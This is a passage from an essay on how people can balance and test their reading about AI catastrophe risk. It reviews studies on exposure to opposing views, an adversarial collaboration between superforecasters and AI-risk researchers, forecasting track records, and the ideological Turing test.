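Short logs also miss uncommon arguments by chance. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes the same problem in interview research, where small samples pick up only the most common themes. If one article in 20 mentions an argument, a reader who picks ten articles at random has a 60% chance of missing it.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for arguments about AI risk, so the totals of 30 and 60 are only illustrations. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) applied the method to 1,368 ideas for products and businesses that students had come up with separately. It estimated from the amount of repetition that the narrowest of its five subjects had about 1,000 distinct ideas and the broader ones more than 2,000. It also found that the most unusual ideas were not generally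 the most valuable. If arguments are similar, a reader who has met all the common ones may not be missing much, though students' product ideas are weak evidence for that.

In *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) studied something closer to arguments, namely claims that one thing causes another, such as that a virus causes sickness. They merged three collections of these claims, using software to recognize different wordings of the same cause or effect. They estimated from the overlap that people hold about 10.2 million such claims and that the collections contained 0.2% of them, though the margin of error on that percentage was almost as large as the percentage.

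### Do people change when they see their own balance?

No published trial appears to have tested whether keeping a log by hand changes what people read or believe about AI or any other disputed subject. The closest evidence comes from software that tracks the political news people read and shows them whether it leans left or right.

Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tested a browser extension that showed a cartoon tightrope walker who leaned over as the user's reading that week became more one-sided. The extension also suggested sites that would restore the balance. A control group installed the extension but received no feedback for the first 28 days.

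Among people whose reading leaned liberal, those who got feedback moved 0.28 points toward the center on an 11-point scale, while the control group moved 0.15. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. For the typical user in this group, who visited news sites 187 times every four weeks, the difference would mean about four more visits to a strongly conservative site such as Fox News, or 20 more to a neutral one.

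The 42 people whose reading leaned conservative moved much further toward the center, by 0.99 points with feedback and 0.83 without it. Chance could easily explain the difference. The control group's large shift matters for anyone who keeps a log, because people who start after an unusually lopsided month will often read more evenly the next month whatever they do. All the participants had chosen to install the extension, and Munson and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

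A newer and larger experiment suggests that information about one's own balance may matter less than an easy way to change it. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) recruited more than 3,000 Facebook users and showed some of them a screen where they could follow or unfollow news pages from across the political spectrum with one click. Among people who saw the screen with no further information, 73% changed at least one page. Across all versions of the screen, the political slant of the pages people followed fell by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the gap between partisans and independents, and the change was still there four weeks later.

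One version also showed people how far the pages they followed leaned left or right, much as the totals in a log would. It worked about as well as the version without that information. Most participants could already guess their own slant fairly well (the correlation between their guesses and the real figure was 0.61). They knew much less about how reliable their sources were, for which the paper gives a correlation of 0.19 in one place and 0.13 in another.

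Braghieri and colleagues gave another group only information about reliability and no screen for changing pages. This group added an average of 0.09 pages, compared with 2.02 for people who got the same information and the screen. No group received only information about slant, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have had any effect.

People who keep a log may therefore learn little from the totals for each stance and more from the column recording how each item reached them. When Braghieri and colleagues asked participants how they usually came to follow a news page, 72% said that someone had shared its content or that Facebook had recommended it. Only 16% considered how a new page would complement the ones they already followed. The experiment also suggests that readers who dislike what their log shows should change their subscriptions immediately. It involved familiar news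 outlets, though, and people may be worse at judging the slant of their reading on AI risk.

*Compass* (2026) comes closer to real-time logging because its notifications prompt people to reflect on their feed while they scroll. Only eight people tried the full system and seven tried a simpler one, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. None of these tools prompted people to consider whether the opposite of an item would have reached them, so that part of the log remains untested.

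### Where a log can mislead

Keeping a log takes effort, and most people would probably give up within weeks. Automatic tracking is easier but can miss most of what a person reads. The first version of the tightrope extension recorded only news stories that people opened from the sites Digg and Reddit. Of its 178 users, only six opened enough stories in three months to complete the experiment. Someone who can't log everything could log one week in every two months, as long as they choose the weeks in advance. If they choose afterward, they may skip the weeks when they read nothing but their favorite authors.

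Even a record of everything that appeared on a screen would be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news platform, cautions that logs don't capture all exposure, that clicks are an incomplete measure of attention, and that a variety of publishers is not the same as a variety of political views. A person could read about AI risk in ten publications and find the same position in all of them.

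An item's stance can be hard to decide. The imaginary reader marked both pieces on institutions as "skeptical", but both are mainly about how fast society will change, and someone else might mark them as "neither". That would cut the skeptical share of the log from 30% to 10%. A reader has an incentive to choose "skeptical" if they want to feel balanced and "neither" if they want to complain about bias. One safeguard is to have someone with the opposite view label the same items without seeing the first set of labels.

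It also helps to judge the item itself and not its author's reputation. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) asked 150 people how the Wall Street Journal's coverage of the economy leaned. After seeing data on the articles, 101 correctly called it neutral, but a third still got it wrong.

A log also misses whatever influenced the reader before it began. The imaginary reader's first entry is from spring 2026, but their p(doom) was already 10%, perhaps because of a film, a teacher or an older sibling. They can list these influences from memory, but will probably remember the ones that make a good story. The column for changes in p(doom) is also unreliable, because people often can't tell what changed their minds. Recording p(doom) before opening an item at least prevents the reader from adjusting the starting figure afterward.

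Finally, a count of items doesn't measure their quality. Coxon's post and the essay on normal technology each take up one row, although the post takes a minute to read and the essay makes a detailed case that the reader didn't finish reading. Recording the time spent on each item would help a little. The reader could also even out the log's six-to-three split by reading three bad posts that mock doomers, but would learn almost nothing about the best case against their own view.

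## Reading and talking to the other side

People who decide to read the other side on AI risk usually start with opponents they have heard of, who are often the ones their own side likes to quote. A skeptic might look up Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.99%, and a concerned reader might look up a critic who calls the worry a cult. Both would have more balanced exposure logs but learn little about the best case against their own view, so they would do better to choose their reading by a rule.

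### Choosing what to read

Before opening anything, the reader should write down a rule for how many texts to read, where to get them and when to stop. Suppose a third of the essays on the other side are weak. Someone who reads until they find a weak one has a 56% chance of stopping within two essays, and will be left with a bad argument as their last impression. Someone who commits to reading six essays will, on average, read two weak ones and four better ones.

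A reader can choose some texts by asking two or three opponents to each recommend a single piece. This protects against picking easy targets, though opponents may recommend what best persuades newcomers rather than what has the best evidence. It helps to ask opponents who also disagree with one another, because a reader concerned about AI risk who asks only admirers of Narayanan and Kapoor may never hear of Bender.

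The reader can choose the other texts at random from a defined pool. Field's survey used a mailing list made up mostly of NeurIPS authors, and NeurIPS publishes its authors' names with their papers, so a reader could pick names at random and look for anything each person has written about AI risk. Most will have written nothing. If one in ten has written something, finding four texts will take about 40 names. The other 36 people have opinions too, but a reader who follows only the most quoted people would never think to ask about them.

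A reference list is a more convenient pool to draw from. Its compiler has already filtered it, but the reader at least knows who compiled it.

### A month of reading

The table gives a plan for a reader on each side, at about five hours a week. The texts are real, but the nominations are invented.

| Week | How the reader chooses | Concerned reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opponent's nomination | "AI as Normal Technology" | "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" |
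| 2 | A nomination from a different kind of opponent | Bender's "Artificial Intelligence" | BlueDot's summary of gradual disempowerment, then the longer work |
| 3 | Two texts drawn by lot | From the skeptical sources cited by Swoboda and colleagues | From the Montréal course's core readings |
| 4 | A direct exchange, then an hour's conversation with an opponent | The Kokotajlo–Ball "anti-debate" | The Kokotajlo–Ball "anti-debate" |

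The exchange in the last week is between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, and the policy writer Dean Ball. Boeree explains the format in *Anti-Debate*. They first debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI, and then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack their own arguments and look for common ground. Because the subject was regulation, the exchange bears only indirectly on the probability of catastrophe.

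Before reading each text, the reader writes down their p(doom) and how far they expect it to move. Afterward, they write down how far it moved and which argument moved it. The imaginary reader who kept the exposure log finished at 18%. They might drop to 15% after the first week. They might stay there after the second, because Bender's objection to the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't settle what the systems will do. They might then rise to 16% after drawing a weaker essay than they expected, and end at 14% after the conversation.

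### Experiments with opposing sources

The best-known warning against reading the other side comes from American politics. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, news outlets and nonprofits on the other side. The researchers did not tell participants in advance that the messages would come from the other side.

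Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale (0.11 standard deviations, p = 0.008). Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but chance could easily explain that. For the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question about the account's posts correctly, the estimated effect was 0.60 points.

That figure is larger mostly because of how it is calculated, not because people who paid more attention reacted more strongly. The method assumes that the offer affected only people who complied with it, so a stricter definition of compliance divides the same overall effect among fewer people.

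Bail and colleagues couldn't determine why the Republicans' views changed. The account mostly reposted messages from prominent people and organizations, which tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and seeing more political content of any kind might have had the same effect. For AI risk, the nearest equivalent would be following the other camp's best-known accounts on X, where a reader would see many slogans and few complete arguments.

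Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a larger experiment and found no backfire. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third saw an offer to subscribe to four liberal news outlets, another third saw an offer for four conservative ones, and the rest saw no offer. About half of those who saw an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. Two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

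The offers changed what people read, creating a gap between the two groups' news sites that was 14% as large as the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. Political opinions did not detectably change, although the sample was big enough to detect quite small effects. Compared with offers of outlets from people's own side, offers of opposing outlets slightly narrowed the difference between their feelings toward the two parties, by 0.58 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

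Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed. Someone who follows a few opponents on AI risk should therefore visit their pages directly instead of relying on the feed.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla made a much larger change to people's news diets. In September 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. Compared with viewers who kept their usual habits, those paid to switch became more likely to believe that Covid-19 can cause lasting illness and more favorable to voting by mail. They also became more likely to think that Fox would not report something bad about Donald Trump. Most went back to their old habits when the payments stopped, and the effects had largely faded two months later.

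The viewers watched CNN instead of Fox, so they heard more from one side and less from the other. Levy's participants added a few outlets to otherwise unchanged feeds. This may be one reason opinions moved in the CNN experiment but not in Levy's, though the amount of exposure also differed greatly. If the same is true of AI risk, a reader might learn more by giving up a favorite newsletter for a month than by adding an opposing one.

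These three experiments concerned party politics, where people's loyalties are unusually strong. The little evidence about AI risk shows no backfire. Field's short warnings did not clearly move AI experts either way, and most of the people who changed their estimates after Soares's talk at Harvard moved toward the speaker's view.

### Chatbots as opponents

More recent trials have used AI systems to argue with people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, from 2025, describes debates in which the opponent was either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further toward their opponent's position, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement. This is only a correlation, and participants may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because they found themselves agreeing with it.

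*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a later experiment in which talking to a chatbot that presented evidence weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even when they thought it was human. This suggests that the evidence matters even when it doesn't seem to come from a neutral machine.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) comes closer to two-sided reading. It recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on Covid-19 and climate change and had them judge factual claims. Some saw two AI systems argue opposite sides, while others heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. It concludes in favor of debate.

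A reader could use the same format by asking two chatbots to debate whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. But the researchers could check whether people's judgments improved because they knew which claims about Covid-19 and climate change were accurate. Nobody can yet check an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, so a reader whose estimate falls from 30% to 20% may have become better informed or may only have been swayed by a chatbot that argues well.

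### Telling backfire from learning

A *backfire effect* occurs when an argument moves people further from the position it supports. This reaction can be defensive, but it can also be reasonable.

A concerned reader might lower their p(doom) from 50% to 35% to allow for skeptical work they haven't yet read. If the work is unconvincing, they should go back up to 50%. An experimenter who measured their p(doom) just before and after the reading would record a 15-point rise in response to skeptical arguments, because the reader had learned that the other side's best case was weaker than it might have been.

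The forecasts in the monthly plan help separate the two. A reader who has properly allowed for what they expect to find should be surprised in both directions. If eight skeptical texts in a row raise a concerned reader's p(doom), the reader should be suspicious, because that would happen only once in 256 times if rises and falls were equally likely. By the fourth text, the reader should have expected the fifth to disappoint and adjusted in advance. The same test applies to a skeptic who becomes more relaxed after every warning.

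The reason a reader gives for changing their view is also informative. An author's failure to explain how institutions would slow down an AI that improves itself is a reason to give the author's conclusion less weight, but finding the author's side insufferable is not. Nguyen's warning about echo chambers applies here, because someone whose community has taught them to expect bad faith may count each opposing text as more proof of it.

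People can also learn something without changing their p(doom). Levy's participants came to dislike the other party slightly less without changing their opinions, and a month of reading might do the same for a skeptic who had assumed that worried researchers were cranks.

### Is there a duty to read opponents?

The philosopher Alex Worsnip argued in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019) that it is wrong to get one's news only or overwhelmingly from outlets that share one's politics, even if one's politics are correct. An outlet can mislead its audience without printing anything false, by choosing which stories to cover and which facts to stress. Checking each report for accuracy won't reveal this slant. People's preferred outlets have also helped to shape their idea of what is reliable, which weakens the defense that those outlets are more reliable than the other side's.

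Worsnip was writing about political news, but the argument also applies well to AI risk, where every text on a course might be accurate and the selection still lopsided. Under this argument, people with only a passing interest in AI risk can reasonably skip both sides' literature if they also avoid strong opinions on the subject.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl argues that the duty to listen has limits. He takes engaging open-mindedly with an argument to mean being willing to lose confidence in one's view if each step seems compelling and one can't find a flaw. But people can know that an argument is misleading without knowing where it goes wrong. For example, someone who can't fault a clever proof that motion is impossible still knows that things move. Fantl concludes that people in this position shouldn't be willing to lose confidence, so they shouldn't engage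 open-mindedly. He thinks they often shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either, partly because doing so can deceive the other person into thinking they might change their minds.

Fantl's argument lets a person dismiss a counterargument only if they know it is misleading. Somebody with a p(doom) of 20% doesn't claim to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so they can't use the argument to dismiss the case for 1% or for 90%. A skeptic at 0.1% might claim to know that there will be no catastrophe, but would have to explain why well-informed people disagree. Fantl's argument is more useful for particular steps in a scenario. A security engineer who knows that an attack can't work doesn't have to become less confident just because the scenario that includes it is well written.

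### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views agree on methods and examine their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

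FRI recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in fields related to the risks. In an earlier FRI tournament, all 11 skeptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

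FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other texts that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, so in effect the other side chose their reading. The skeptics and the concerned participants then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

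The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is stricter than many people's idea of "doom".

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
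| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The gap shrank by only 8% on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of the odds as an equal step.

Even this may overstate the effect of the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, just before the project began. FRI had no control group, so it couldn't measure how far estimates would have moved without the discussions. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

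### Four explanations for the gap

FRI tested four possible reasons for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. Skeptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case in much the same way. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group was worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and incentives for companies to be careless.

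Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) own team judged how well the lists matched and did not ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained without being asked that it hadn't. A commenter on FRI's post about the study also noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its argument that survival would require many things to go right.

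FRI also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and forecast the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

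For a typical pair, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer to that question would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A "yes" would widen it to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly more at all. A "no", which both people consider more likely, would reassure the concerned person and narrow the gap, but most of it would remain.

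The groups' estimates were closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one would occur in each period. The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

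| | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

By these figures, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of the narrowing comes from the broader list of outcomes. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the broader list over the same period it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years removed most of the remaining gap.

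The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics thought developing robots, adopting AI and automating the last few human tasks would take much longer.

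The remaining explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on FRI's post pointed out that this willingness would count as a difference in worldview only if they reasoned the same way about other subjects. If they did so only for AI, it might be special pleading.

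The groups also trusted different people. FRI asked how participants would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of AI risk by 2030. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would make no difference. The skeptics would have learned most from superforecasters becoming worried.

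### Would different reading have closed the gap?

Eight weeks of hearing each other's arguments did not close much of the gap between skeptics and worried people. This is evidence against the simplest account of how information diets affect p(doom), which is that the two sides disagree because each has missed the other's arguments, and most people would change their minds if they read them.

The evidence on how people respond to the other side's arguments is stronger for the skeptics than for the concerned group. The skeptics spent longer on the project, worked through a reading list from the other side and questioned its experts. Rosenberg and colleagues report no matching list for the concerned group, whose members encountered skeptical arguments mainly through the forum and the calls. Nobody seems to have tested how 80 hours with the best skeptical work would affect a concerned person's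 views.

Prior reading also matters more for the concerned group. Someone who had read about AI risk for five hours a week over five years would have spent 1,300 hours on it, so another 31 would have added about 2%. Eighty hours was probably a much larger share of the time the skeptics had ever spent reading about the subject.

Another difficulty is that FRI chose people who already disagreed strongly. The skeptics had heard arguments for concern throughout the 2022 tournament and still ended below 1%, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. In the comments on FRI's post, some readers thought the result was therefore weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Others replied that the tournament had not selected superforecasters for skepticism, and they hadn't changed their forecasts much there either. Both points have some merit, but 22 people are too few to show which is right.

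If the skeptics were consistent, they could not have expected their estimates to move far. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because otherwise their estimate should already be higher. The skeptics' small shift is therefore roughly what they should have predicted, whether or not the arguments were good. The concerned group could have moved much further, but its median fell by only five percentage points.

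Earlier reading may also have shaped how participants judge arguments. People could learn to distrust long chains of reasoning from years among forecasters, or to rely on them from years on LessWrong. If so, the information diet had already shaped participants' judgment before the project began, much as Oxford and Harvard shaped that of G. A. Cohen's generation of philosophers. The collaboration can't rule this out, and if it is true, reading the missing arguments is a weak remedy for people with settled views.

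Some of the other evidence fits that pattern. At the Harvard talk, people who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. On X, switching the algorithmic feed on shifted people's opinions, but switching it off had no detectable effect. So a newcomer to AI risk would probably gain more from a month of balanced reading than someone who has argued about it for ten years.

Adversarial collaborations rarely convert anyone on other subjects either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported changing their views, 24% did not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished,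 so the sample leaves out people who abandoned a collaboration. Most of these scholars also had new experimental data, unlike people arguing about a catastrophe in 2100.

Participants were not very good at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often said that specific new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI. After about ten minutes of thought, the typical concerned forecaster said that two separate events in which AI killed many people by 2030 would make them more worried about existential catastrophe. After about an hour, the typical answer was that they would make them less worried. Readers' predictions about how their own reading will change their views deserve similar caution.

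### How the two camps' forecasts have fared

Most of the collaboration's questions will not resolve until 2030. The 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, provides an earlier comparison between superforecasters and domain experts. These groups were not the same as the collaboration's, although the collaboration's skeptics all came from the tournament, and the tournament's experts were more worried about AI than its superforecasters were.

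Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
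| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single outcome. A skeptic who relied on slow progress still has reason to become less confident.

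The experts overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Forecasts of AI progress can also be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, to reach about 90% in 2025. The best score ended the year near 80%. Epoch AI does not say whether those forecasters were worried about catastrophe.

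In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. So although the superforecasters predicted AI benchmarks poorly, and worse than the experts did, that doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are more accurate. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

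## The ideological Turing test

Readers who have spent a month on the other side's arguments can check how well they understood them with an *ideological Turing test*. They state the opposing view as if they believed it, and people who do believe it judge whether the writer is one of them. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011, in a post now available as Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think but that conservatives couldn't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to measure this by joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman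 would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin soon tried a looser version by writing liberal arguments for a blog's readers. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they already knew he was a libertarian, so they were looking for mistakes.

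### Running and scoring a test

Online contests usually replace the chat room with written answers, as Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Test* explains. To test whether people concerned about AI risk understand skeptics, an organizer writes questions and recruits people from each side. The skeptics answer honestly, and the concerned people answer as if they were skeptics. The organizer removes the names and shuffles the answers. A separate group of skeptics marks each person's answers as genuine or fake, and the organizer compares how often these judges accepted the impostors with how often they accepted the real skeptics. Swapping the roles tests whether skeptics understand concerned people.

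Comparing the impostor's results with those of real skeptics is necessary because judges also reject some genuine answers. An impostor accepted by 60% of judges has done badly if 95% accept a typical real skeptic, but perfectly if only 60% do.

Suppose 20 judges read answers from one impostor and one real skeptic. They accept the impostor 12 times (60%) and the skeptic 14 times (70%). If two more judges had accepted the impostor, the scores would have been equal. Treating the judgments as independent, the standard error of the 10-point gap is

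√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from a 19-point lead for the impostor to a 39-point lead for the skeptic. So the result can't show which of them was more convincing.

If the true acceptance rates are 60% and 70%, the organizer needs about 350 judgments of each person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 judges, almost anyone can claim to have passed, because even an impostor accepted by 9 of them would not differ significantly from the skeptic accepted by 14. The organizer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap counts as failing, and collect enough judgments to rule out a gap of that size.

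To learn about concerned people in general, the organizer needs many impostors, because judges who read the same answers tend to react alike. Hundreds of judgments of one impostor provide information only about that impostor. The formula for authors who learned from one another also applies here. If judgments of the same answers have a correlation of 0.1, 400 judgments are equivalent to about 82 independent ones when spread over ten impostors and about 308 when spread over 100.

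### Experiments on other subjects

No published experiment appears to have used the test on AI risk. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used it to measure open-mindedness about Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They recruited 100 people in Britain on each side of each subject. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side had written them.

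An impostor's reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as strongly as they did, on average, with genuine reasons.

| Position argued | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of impostors' reasons | Impostors' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
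| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

Impostors' ratings were close to the genuine ones on veganism and Brexit, but less close on vaccines. The pass rates depend heavily on the threshold. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, so a vegan could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When Brand and colleagues required clear agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

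The raters also never had to say whether a reason was genuine. Brand and colleagues had put every reason into the first person and cut out insults, such as a remark that vaccine opponents were "idiots". The edits helped them measure content but removed some of the slips that would have exposed an impostor.

People who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the stricter test disagreed that the other side was immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the threshold used in the table, the figures were 58% and 56%. The study can't show whether understanding opponents makes people more charitable or charitable people try harder to understand.

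Brand and colleagues expected people who spent more time researching a subject, or discussing it with opponents, to pass more often, but found no evidence of this. If AI risk is similar, someone with a long exposure log may still be unable to state the other side's case.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an American experiment that was closer to Caplan's design. In it, 902 people wrote at least 100 words each on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half, chosen at random, had to lie, and all could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 people each judged whether 16 of the statements were sincere. They did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

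A statistical model trained on the statements classified about 70% of them correctly, so the fake statements differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. An impostor can therefore pass because the judges are poor. One commenter objected that anyone can write a paragraph and that judges need to ask follow-up questions. The article also cites a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, so results vary with the subject or the task. Americans hear about both parties constantly, but most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little about instrumental convergence. Skeptics might therefore have more trouble passing as people worried about AI risk than Democrats had passing as Republicans.

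Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used the test to change people's views. Their 203 participants, recruited through a university, argued about issues such as abortion law, either for their own side or for the other. To win, they had to make the better argument and convince judges that they meant it. People who wrote for the other side shifted their views 0.91 standard deviations toward it or toward the middle, while those who wrote for their own side barely shifted. Most of the change remained two to six weeks later. Only 52 participants were in the writing part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

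Participants whom judges found authentic did not change their minds more than the others, so the shift seems to have come from preparing the other side's case, however convincing the result was. A concerned reader who spends an evening writing as a skeptic may end with a lower p(doom) without having learned anything about AI, and the reverse may happen to a skeptic. As with reading, it helps to record one's p(doom) before and after the exercise.

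### Chatbots as impostors and judges

Language models are good at writing text that passes as human. PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* reports on a study that compared AI-written answers with politicians' own. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Reddit arguments to write comments that fit a given ideology. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people distinguished AI-written justifications for choices from human ones better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. The organizer of a contest on AI risk therefore couldn't count on judges to notice that an entrant had used a chatbot.

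Sounding like a partisan doesn't necessarily make a message more persuasive. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write political messages for an experiment with 4,955 people. The messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, but telling GPT-4 to imitate a party's language and beliefs made no significant difference to their persuasiveness.

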